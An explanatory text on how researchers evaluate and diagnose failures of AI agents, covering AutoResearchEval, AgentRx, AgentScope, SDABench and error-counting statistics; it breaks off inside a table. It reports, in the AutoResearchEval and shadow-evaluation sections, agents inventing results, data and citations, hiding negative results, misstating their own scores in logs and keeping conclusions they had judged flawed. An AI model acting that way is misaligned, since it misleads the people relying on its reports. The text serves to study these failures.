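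Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built a grader of this second kind. Eight agents, each a different combination of model and software framework, attempted the same 100 research tasks, which were based on published papers and ran from the first idea to a written report. This produced 800 runs, averaging 92 steps each. Experts read some of the records and listed 45 failure patterns, such as a report that contradicts the agent's own code, but they did not have time to check all 800 runs for every pattern.

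The AI grader goes through the files one research stage at a time and must cite a line number, a file name or an exact value for each problem it reports. A separate program rejects analyses that skip a stage or give too little evidence, and the grader must then redo them. Finally, the grader matches each problem to one of the 45 patterns.

To validate the grader, Fei and colleagues compared its findings with those of three experts on 50 runs. They also tested a simpler grader, which read only the transcript and gave its judgment in a single pass.

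| Measure | Transcript only | All files |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |

The first row makes the simpler grader look better than it is. Most patterns are absent from most runs, so two graders who nearly always answer "absent" will agree most of the time even if neither has read anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

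κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. For the grader with all the files, a kappa of 0.75 and an agreement of 92.1% imply a chance rate of about 68%. The grader's agreement was therefore about 24 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

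*Recall* is the share of the experts' findings that the grader also made, and *precision* is the share of the grader's findings that the experts also made. For every 100 patterns the experts found in the runs, the grader with all the files misses about 19 and adds 14 that the experts did not find. The grader with only the transcript misses more than 36 and adds 27.

Fei and colleagues conclude that detecting such failures requires access to the files. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the better grader also had detailed instructions and a program that sent weak analyses back. To measure the effect of the files alone, they would have to give both graders the same instructions and checks. They also used the same 50 runs to refine the list of patterns, so the grader may do worse on other runs. They trust the labels less for patterns that require judging the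 quality of the agent's thinking, because the experts found these harder to agree on.

Run records can also show whether the model or the software framework around it caused a failure. When Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause, 14 of the 18 in which the agent had computed the wrong quantity came from the CORE-Agent framework. All six failures to install the required software came from another framework, OpenCode. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in its best-suited kind of framework at the medium setting, but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. An evaluator who tested the model in just one framework could easily mistake that framework's weaknesses for the model's.

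Comparing the report with the files does not reveal an error that appears in both. In the supernova task, the agent's code estimated the Hubble constant, and its report repeated the estimate from the code's output. Finding that error takes knowledge of the subject that is in neither the report nor the files.

### One early mistake and five symptoms

By now an evaluator may have a long list of errors for one failed run, many with the same cause. In an invented example, a chain of shops asks an agent whether a price rise on 1 July reduced its daily sales. The sales file has one row for each day of 2025, with the day written before the month. At step 3, the agent writes code that reads the month first, so 3 April becomes 4 March.

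| Step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 | The code reads the month before the day |
| 5 | The code drops 221 of the 365 rows, because no month has a number above 12 |
| 8 | A chart of daily sales has points only for the first 12 days of each month |
| 11 | The comparison of sales before and after 1 July puts 72 of the remaining 144 days in the wrong group |
| 14 | Saturdays no longer look busier than other days, so the agent stops adjusting for the day of the week |
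| 17 | The agent reports that the price rise had no effect and recommends another one |

After step 11, half of the days in each group belong in the other, so any real difference between the two periods largely disappears and "no effect" looks like a careful finding. The code never crashed, because the agent had set it to leave unreadable dates blank.

The methods described so far would differ in what they find in this run. An automatic test that checks against the correct answer would mark the run as a failure but wouldn't locate the cause. A retail expert who read only the report might well accept it. A grader that opened the files would find that the analysis covers 144 days instead of 365, and would probably record an error at step 5.

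The decisive error is at step 3, because none of the other five errors would have occurred if the agent had read the dates correctly there. Correcting step 11 alone would not have corrected the result, since 221 days would still be missing. An evaluator who counted all six errors equally would conclude that the agent is worst at analysis, although its only independent mistake was in loading the data.

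### Tracing a failure back automatically

In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), human annotators traced 170 failed runs from customer service, cloud computing, web research and other work. They first marked every error in a run, then looked for the critical one, the earliest from which the agent did not recover. This took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in total. On 30 runs that three annotators labelled independently, the average kappa between pairs was 0.89, so trained people can do this consistently.

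AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built to automate the work, has four stages:

1. It converts the run record into a standard list of steps.
2. It writes rules that the run should obey. Some come from the descriptions of the agent's tools and from any written policy. Others come from earlier steps in the same run. If a shop's database returns a list of T-shirts, for instance, the number that the agent gives the customer has to match the list.
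3. It checks each step against the rules that apply there, using a program where possible and an AI model otherwise. It records every violation along with the evidence.
4. An AI model reads the run and the violations, with a checklist of nine types of failure. It picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain why the run failed, and names the type.

In the sales example, a natural rule would be that after loading, the table must have as many rows as the file. The run breaks this rule at step 5, so the model in the last stage still has to work out that step 3 caused the missing rows.

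Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with an AI model that read the run and the list of failure types but not the rules or the checklist. The table shows how often each picked exactly the same step as the human annotators.

| Type of work | Median steps per run | AI model alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Faults in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
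| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier studies | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The high scores for cloud services are largely due to the short runs. A random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. On the two types of work with more than 30 steps per run, AgentRx picked the wrong step in most cases. Barke and colleagues tried several versions, and the table gives the best version's scores for each type of work, so an evaluator who had to choose a version in advance could expect somewhat lower scores. For cloud services, the best version used the checklist without the rule violations.

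AgentRx can mistake a late symptom for the cause of a failure. In one web task, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the file. At step 51, a content filter blocked it, and it gave an answer without evidence. AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter instead of the earlier assumption. Its advantage is its low cost. A cheaper version that writes all its rules at once costs about $0.18 per run, while an annotator needs more than 20 minutes.

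*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, called AgentScope. It turns the run into a graph. Each point is a step, labelled with its purpose, reasoning and action, and lines show which steps depend on which. AgentScope then searches the graph for ten types of failure, such as repeating a step for no reason or taking an action that contradicts the plan. It keeps all the possible failures it finds until the end, when an AI model chooses the one whose later effects best explain the bad result.

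That target differs from the earliest error without which the run would have succeeded. In the sales example, AgentScope might choose step 11, where the comparison of the two periods goes wrong, even if it also detected the misread dates.

To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail, so they knew which step was responsible. Without access to the correct solution, AgentScope found the exact step in 30% to 35% of the 303 runs, depending on the AI model it used. A model that read the whole run in one pass found it in at most 3.3%. But AgentScope probably had an advantage, because the inserted errors were of the same ten types it looks for.

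AgentScope's advantage was smaller on a set of real failures that other researchers had labelled. For runs of hand-built agent systems, it found the exact step in 22% to 26% of cases. With GPT-5.1, it did slightly worse than simply having the model judge each step in turn (22.4% against 24.1%). Bi and colleagues attribute part of this to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope often chose a later step in the same chain of errors. Two tools can therefore give different results for the same run because they are looking for different things, and an evaluator who combines their output will record one type of error under several stages.

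Both tools are more useful for narrowing the search for an error than for identifying the exact step. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope came within three steps of the inserted error in 54% of runs, so a person could start reading at the step it flagged and work backwards. The evaluator can then test a suspected decisive error by correcting that step and letting the agent continue. Near the ability limit, one successful continuation proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. The evaluator has to continue the run several times both with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

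## Counting errors so that a cluster is real

Evaluators can count the errors in a set of runs by task type and by stage. But a high count for one type or stage doesn't always mean that errors are concentrated there. The agent may have had more chances to make those errors, or the evaluator may have run one hard task ten times and counted the same mistake each time.

### Errors per opportunity

An error can occur only in runs that reach the point where it is possible. An agent that never gets its code to work can't draw a wrong conclusion from the output. In an invented example, an evaluator counts wrong conclusions in two types of task:

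| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 100 |
| Runs that reached the conclusion stage | 300 | 40 |
| Wrong conclusions | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong conclusions per run | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong conclusions per run that reached the stage | 10% | 50% |

Type A has more wrong conclusions, but an agent that reaches the conclusion stage is five times as likely to draw a wrong conclusion in type B. Someone reading a finished type B report needs the 50% figure, because the other 60 runs produced no conclusion.

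The same figure gives a rough forecast of how many conclusions would be wrong if someone fixed the earlier stages. If all 100 type B runs reached a conclusion and half of the conclusions were still wrong, the count would rise from 20 to 50, although the agent would be no worse at drawing conclusions. The forecast is rough because the 60 runs that stopped early may have been on harder tasks.

### SDABench: error rates in scientific data analysis

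Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, applied this kind of counting to SDABench, their test set for scientific data analysis. It has six types of task:

- **Descriptive:** summarise the measurements.
- **Exploratory:** look for patterns that might be worth testing.
- **Inferential:** judge whether a sample supports a broader claim.
- **Predictive:** estimate an unknown or future value.
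- **Causal:** estimate how an intervention changes an outcome.
- **Mechanistic:** explain the process that produced an outcome.

SDABench has 6,000 questions on synthetic data and 527 on real data, covering biology, chemistry, environmental science, geography and physics. Each question has one version with four answer options and one without. To make the synthetic data, an AI model proposed scientific scenarios and the equations linking their variables, and a program generated 50 datasets from them. Another program calculated the correct answers.

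Shi and colleagues tested 15 models, including two versions of a small model that they trained on some of the synthetic questions. Their main results come from the 2,400 synthetic questions they held out from this training, 400 for each task type. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

| Task type | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 with answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
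| Descriptive | 94.75% | 94.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Inferential | 67.25% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 78.5% |
| Exploratory | 53.75% | 48.25% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Causal | 52.75% | 43.5% | 39.75% | 40.75% |
| Mechanistic | 47% | 35.75% | 70% | 83% |
| Predictive | 34.5% | 53.75% | 34.5% | 58.25% |

All three models did best on descriptive tasks, but GPT-5.4 did worst on predictive tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on mechanistic ones and Kimi K2.5 on exploratory ones. When GPT-5.4 could choose from four options, its accuracy on mechanistic tasks rose from 47% to 83%, and causal tasks became its weakest type.

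To find out where the analyses went wrong, Shi and colleagues divided them into five stages:

| Stage | Error |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model misunderstands what the question asks |
| Variable | It analyses the wrong variables |
| Function | It chooses the wrong method or applies it incorrectly |
| Relationship | It is wrong about whether or how variables affect each other |
| Conclusion | It draws a conclusion that its analysis does not support |

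They labelled only the first error in each wrong answer, then calculated a normalised error rate:

NER_E(S) = n_E(S) / o_E(S)

Here S is a set of questions, such as all the predictive ones, n_E(S) is the number of errors of type E in S, and o_E(S) is the number of questions in S where an error of type E could occur. For example, a question about the average of a single column involves no relationship between variables, so it isn't counted in o_E(S) when E is an error about such relationships.

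Function errors were most common in predictive tasks (37.7%), followed by inferential (23.0%) and descriptive tasks (13.4%). Relationship errors were the most frequent type in mechanistic (32.1%) and exploratory tasks (29.9%). Conclusion errors were most common in inferential tasks (10.2%), where models misjudged whether a result was statistically significant. Shi and colleagues conclude that relationship errors overtake function errors as tasks get harder. Predictive tasks don't fit this pattern, because they had the lowest average accuracy and the highest rate of function errors.

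The weakest models often chose the wrong variables. Stronger models made fewer scope and variable errors, but they still made function, relationship and conclusion errors. Function errors were the most common type for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer of these and more relationship errors.

Part of this shift to later stages could come from labelling only the first error. Suppose two models each choose the wrong method for 20% of the questions on which they have the right variables. The weaker model has the right variables for 50 of 100 questions, so it makes 10 first errors at the function stage. The stronger model has them for 90, so it makes 18. The stronger model seems worse at choosing methods, although both are equally good at it. Dividing by the number of questions corrects this only if the evaluator excludes questions on which the model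 had already made an error. Shi and colleagues do not explain how they decided where an error could occur, or who assigned the labels.

SDABench also has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a scientist would score above 34.5% on the predictive questions. After training on similar questions, a small Llama model rose from 5% to 53%, five percentage points behind GPT-5.4, so many of the original errors may have come from unfamiliarity with this kind of question. On the real data, the three models for which Shi and colleagues report results again scored lower on exploratory and predictive tasks than on descriptive and inferential ones, so the broad ranking of task types may hold outside the synthetic data.

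### Why 100 runs can be worth only 18

Chance can also make errors look concentrated, and repeated runs make this easy to miss. Suppose an evaluator runs a system ten times on each of ten tasks, and 50 of the 100 runs fail. The system may have failed five tasks every time and completed the other five every time. In that case, every run of a task gave the same result, and the evaluator has learned about ten tasks, not 100.

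Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, the runs are independent and the effective sample size is 100. If ρ is 1, runs of the same task always agree and the effective sample size is 10. If ρ is 0.5, it is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18.

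This can change the conclusion. Say a system fails 60% of its runs on ten spreadsheet tasks and 40% of its runs on ten literature searches, again with ten runs per task. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 percentage points, and the evaluator could conclude that spreadsheets were harder. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −12 to 52 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, for example because one or two of the spreadsheets happened to be unusually hard.

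With a budget of 100 runs, 50 tasks with two runs each would give an effective sample size of 67 at the same correlation. A hundred tasks with one run each would give 100, but the evaluator couldn't tell which tasks the system always fails. SDABench has a milder version of the correlation problem. Its 400 questions of each type come from 50 datasets, about eight per dataset, so one oddly constructed dataset could cause several errors.

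### Systematic and random errors

A task that fails in every run probably has a cause that someone can find and fix, such as a missing instruction. If a task fails in half its runs, trying again may be enough. Telling the two apart takes more than a few runs. If a system has a 50% chance of failing each of 40 tasks and attempts each one three times, about five tasks will fail all three times by chance.

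A success on the second attempt can mislead in the same way. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, varied from 48.3% to 56.2% across three runs of the whole set. Only 52.4% of the mistakes it fixed by retrying stayed fixed the next time it met the task, and 42.9% stayed fixed through a third encounter, so many of the fixes were lucky attempts.

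Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is inconsistent. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and approaches 1 if its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

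On a pass-or-fail task that a system passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias part, (1 − p)², and a variance part, p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance part's share of the total error. It is 0 for a system that always fails five of ten tasks and always passes the other five, and 0.5 for a system with an even chance on all ten. Both systems fail half their runs on average, but only the first system's failures are concentrated in particular tasks that an evaluator should investigate.

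The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer and took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. The answers with longer reasoning were less consistent but about equally accurate. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, although a model may reason for longer because it is already confused.

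In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that were inconsistent stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An evaluator can use the same method to see which errors remain. The unsupported Hubble constant in Rawat and Flek's study, for example, would remain. But averaging is impractical for many agents, because an agent can't take back a sent email and try again.

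### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors within a run may also depend on each other. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

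The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't make every later turn count as an error, but accuracy still fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. The history's length stayed the same, so length alone could not explain the difference. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

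The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason before each answer. Their accuracy stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. But real agents often need their earlier work, and the researchers estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures on three sets of agent tasks looked similar to self-conditioning. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the experiment because it is based on the researchers' own reading of failures that others had labelled.

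The models seem to have struggled mainly with keeping track of the total, since they were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Similarly, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of extra text into the context damaged a counter that the model updated at every step far more than it damaged the processing within each step.

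*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence that errors make further errors more likely. In repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous call had done so. In another study, GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one edit had failed. The second comparison is weaker evidence because failed edits are more common on hard tasks, where later edits are also more likely to fail.

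Agents can also benefit from an earlier mistake if they notice it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were the same type and 47.5% when they were different types. All these cases began with a successful recovery, so the results don't cover errors an agent never notices.

An error can also cause trouble because its effects remain in a file or database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. The wrong value stayed in place, but the researchers changed what the new model saw:

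| History that the new model saw | Next values correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50% |
| Original history plus a note without useful information | 51% |
| Original history plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| False history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

Sinha and colleagues improved later answers by replacing a faulty history with a correct one. In this newer experiment, a history that falsely looked correct made the results worse. The model may have used the history to work out what was left to do and so skipped the wrong value, but Pakhomov and colleagues leave the cause open. Most runs used all their allowed steps, so the differences might be smaller with a higher limit.

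Evaluators should report both the number of errors and the number of runs that contain them. If an agent makes 30 unit-conversion errors in 28 runs, it probably has a general problem with units. If all 30 occur in three runs, they may be three mistakes and their consequences.

### How categories change the pattern

Even when the count is correct, which category is largest depends on how the evaluator groups the errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, 40 are unsupported conclusions, 22 come from using the wrong column, 20 from misreading dates and 18 from losing rows. Unsupported conclusions are the largest of these four categories, but if the evaluator combines the other three as "data errors", data errors are the largest, with 60.

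Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They collected more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers covering 19 sets of tests and merged them into six clusters.

| Cluster | Papers mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Choosing and calling tools | 6 |
| Planning and meeting several constraints | 5 |
| Decline over long tasks | 6 |
| Coordination between agents | 2 |
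| Safety and security | 2 |
| Validity of the measurements | 4 |

The numbers reflect what researchers have studied, not how often agents fail. Six papers on tools and two on coordination don't mean that tool errors are three times as common as coordination errors. The last cluster covers problems such as weak tests and leaked answers, which aren't agents' errors.

Some of the mergers are also debatable. Albayaydh and colleagues combined calls to tools that don't exist with making the wrong number of calls, because both concern identifying tools. A developer might prefer to keep them apart, since a list of available tools could prevent the first error but wouldn't stop an agent from repeating a call it had already made. The researchers are somewhat reassured that lists developed by separate teams overlap, but they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

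Lists can also differ in what they treat as the error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has a category called "history error accumulation", for early mistakes that persist and distort later work. The shop-sales analysis with the misread dates would belong there, but in a list based on stages it would go under data loading. Someone comparing the two sets of results might think one agent had trouble with long tasks and the other with files.

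If a list of error categories omits a cause, evaluators may attribute the failures it produces to something else. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs involving several agents working together. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed most of these failures to a different agent. An evaluator relying on those labels might have tried to improve that agent's web searches instead of fixing the software.

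A longer list of categories makes such gaps less likely, but it also creates more opportunities for chance patterns. SDABench's six task types and five stages give 30 combinations. If an evaluator tests each one for an unusually high error rate at the usual 5% level, one or two will probably appear to be clusters even if no real cluster exists. It is safer to look for clusters in half of the tasks and then test only the most promising ones in the other half. All runs of a task have to stay in the same half, or one hard task could produce a cluster in one half and seem to confirm it in the other.

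## Where errors fall in scientific and machine-learning research

An AI agent can make errors at any stage of a research project, from choosing a hypothesis to writing up the result. The largest study of where these errors occur is AutoResearchEval, the set of 800 runs for which Fei and colleagues built the AI grader described earlier. They found far more conclusions that the agent's own work did not support than engineering faults. Two smaller studies, one with expert graders and one with known answers, help test that result.

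### How AutoResearchEval works

Fei and colleagues built 100 tasks in seven fields from a pool of 5,878 scientific papers. They excluded papers that needed laboratory work or private data, and those whose question a single lookup could answer. In each task, the agent learns what scientists believed before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's findings. In 70 of the tasks, the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to an answer. In the other 30, it has a numerical score to improve, and the target is often the best published result.

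The agents planned the research, searched the literature, ran experiments, analyzed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it without human help. Six of the eight agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding framework, each with a different model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek-V4-pro. The other two were GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent attempted each task once.

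The AI grader then recorded which of the 45 failure patterns occurred in each run. Each pattern counts at most once per run, so the total of 12,712 instances averages about 16 patterns per run. This average is a poor measure of how bad the runs were, because the grader's instructions were to find 25 to 40 separate problems in each one, a target that encourages reporting small problems in good work. The differences between patterns are more informative than the total, although the target could distort those too if some problems are easier to find than others.

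### Few engineering faults, many unsupported conclusions

Engineering faults, such as crashes, numerical overflows and broken output files, made up only 7.9% of the instances. The rest were claims that the run's evidence did not support (31.0%), shortcuts and overclaiming (33.5%), and shallow reasoning or a failure to change course (27.6%).

The 7.9% figure exaggerates the contrast, because only seven of the 45 patterns are about engineering. The average engineering pattern occurred in 18% of runs and the average other pattern in 39%, so engineering faults were about half as common as other problems rather than a twelfth as common. The boundary between the two is also debatable. In 72.1% of runs, the code did something different from the method in the report. Fei and colleagues count this as an unsupported claim, but a programmer might well call it an implementation error.

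The same calculation can be done for the stages of the work:

| Stage | Patterns | Average share of runs with each pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 6 | 33% |
| Literature search | 6 | 26% |
| Code and experiments | 8 | 28% |
| Analysis | 7 | 48% |
| Writing | 4 | 60% |
| Self-review | 6 | 37% |
| Several stages at once | 8 | 26% |

Analysis and writing have the highest error rates. Self-review's rate would be 56%, close to writing's, if we excluded two patterns that the grader almost never found, one of which is inventing a flaw in correct work. The search agents that Wang, Feng and colleagues studied also had higher error rates in decisions and final answers than in retrieval.

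Planning had a lower average error rate, but some planning errors were common. In 68.1% of runs, the agent chose a measure that did not fit the research question, which can make all the later work useless even if the agent does that work well.

### The run that improved a problem it had already won

In one scored task, the agent had to recover physical parameters from the solutions of partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe processes such as fluid flow. The score was the agent's average improvement over a reference result across six problems, so one very bad result could outweigh several good ones.

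| Problem | Score after attempt 4 | Score after attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow (fluid in porous material) | −12.1 | −12.1 |
| Second-worst problem | −2.38 | −2.38 |
| Problem the agent chose to improve | +0.38 | +0.79 |
| Other three problems | +0.93, +0.50, +0.50 | +0.93, +0.50, +0.50 |
| Average | −2.03 | −1.96 |

The agent noted in its log that Darcy flow was lowering the average. It made one more attempt at that problem, decided that it couldn't do better with the available data, and used its remaining budget on a problem where it already beat the reference. This raised the average by only 0.07. Improving the Darcy score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have raised it about as much.

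The agent may have been right about the data, since Fei and colleagues do not show that a better Darcy result was possible. But it also overlooked the second-worst problem, where its score of −2.38 never changed after the first attempt. It wrote in its log that it had beaten the reference on five of the six problems, including this one, when the correct number was four. None of this would appear in a count of engineering faults, because the code worked.

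### What every agent did and what only some did

Each agent attempted the same 100 tasks, so the rates are directly comparable:

| Pattern | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion does not follow from the method | 72% | 81% |
| Test that the agent's own set-up makes easy to pass | 64% | 74% |
| Exaggerated findings or hidden negative results | 69% | 88% |
| Claims that no code or log supports | 46% | 77% |
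| Invented sources or data of unknown origin | 13% | 61% |
| Invented citations or steps in the report | 14% | 66% |
| Invented results | 3% | 36% |

All the systems commonly drew unsupported conclusions, but they differed much more in how often they invented evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-max. GPT-5-mini had the highest rates of invented sources and of invented citations or steps.

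In one run, MiniMax-M3 had to combine the results of earlier trials. The tool it used to read one paper reported that the numbers were in images it could not read. The agent then filled in averages from assumed starting values and reported effect sizes and p-values as if the data had been measured. It did use real values for some groups, and it called this step a "reconstruction".

Conclusions that don't follow from the method occurred at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. Fei and colleagues say this of unsupported claims in general, but the rate of claims that no code or log supports varied more, from 46% to 77%. Stronger models also didn't always do better. Opus 4.8 had the fewest instances overall, but it exaggerated its findings or hid negative results in 86% of runs, the second-highest rate. An evaluator who switches to a stronger model may therefore find fewer invented numbers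 but still has to check whether the conclusions follow from the experiments.

Fei and colleagues attribute the shared patterns to the models rather than to the frameworks around them. Their design can't separate the two, because no model ran in more than one framework and six of the eight agents used the same framework. None of the set-ups required the agent to revise its report after finding a flaw, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a better framework could prevent the failures.

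### Flaws that agents found but did not fix

In the most common pattern, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion without revising it.

In one such run, the agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8% of the variation in the data when, as the agent noted, more than 60% was typical. In its own review, the agent wrote that the "headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a basic forecast, but it did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

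Someone who read only the abstract would have come away with a claim that the agent had already rejected. The agent admitted the problem in the same report, so this case does not show whether agents conceal such problems deliberately.

The 82.5% figure needs some caution because the form agents filled in had a field for the weakest point of their work, and an agent that has to name a weak point usually will. The AI grader then had to classify that point as a serious flaw or an ordinary limitation, and Fei and colleagues trust the grader's labels less for this group of patterns. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 60%, but that may not mean its work was better. It also left out critical limitations more often than any other model (79%), and an agent that doesn't name a flaw can't be counted as ignoring it.

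Having only one run per agent on each task matters less for the overall rate. Even if all eight agents always had the same outcome on a task, so that the 800 runs counted as only 100 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval would be about 75% to 90%. But a single run cannot show whether an agent would repeat an error.

The lack of a human control group is more serious. Fei and colleagues write that a human researcher has to fix a broken comparison before publishing, but they did not measure how often people do so. Human researchers also list limitations without changing their conclusions. Running the same grader on the original papers, with their code and data, would show how many of the 45 patterns are common in published research.

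### Two unpublished papers and six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work on their question as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their answer.

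One paper, Personas, examined whether changes to a language model's internal weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other, TabPFN, named after a model that makes predictions from tables, called for an alarm for when such a model becomes less accurate on new data.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments on graphics processors, and web access. The sixth day was an extension that Kirgis and colleagues granted after the agents submitted drafts that did not meet their own standard.

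The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). The graders still found strengths, including the literature reviews and initial ideas similar to their own first ideas.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They ran hundreds of experiments, and the TabPFN agent worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. The only technical obstacle they could not overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, which people had to fix. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

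### Five ways the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures from the run records. The first was poor judgment about what good research requires. The Personas agent picked five traits, including "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait and measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. A model could score well by repeating the vocabulary of its training text, so the test was not convincing evidence that the agent had controlled a personality trait.

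The agents also showed little creativity in responding to criticism, mostly adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of designing a stronger experiment. The TabPFN agent put its paper through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

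A third failure was not starting over after an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never looked for a fundamentally different solution and wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide a better alarm. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure.

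The agents also misjudged their time and money. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had a paid credit for the strongest AI reviewing tool available to it, but one never used its credit.

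These categories overlap. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, despite an instruction to explore for longer. That could count as poor judgment, poor use of time or a failure to follow instructions. The researchers disagree about whether the second failure was a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a count of separate causes.

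### AI reviewers found the same faults

The agents could have known about many of the problems. Each had a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and its final review raised several of the experts' main objections:

| Paper | Expert's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism |
|---|---|---|
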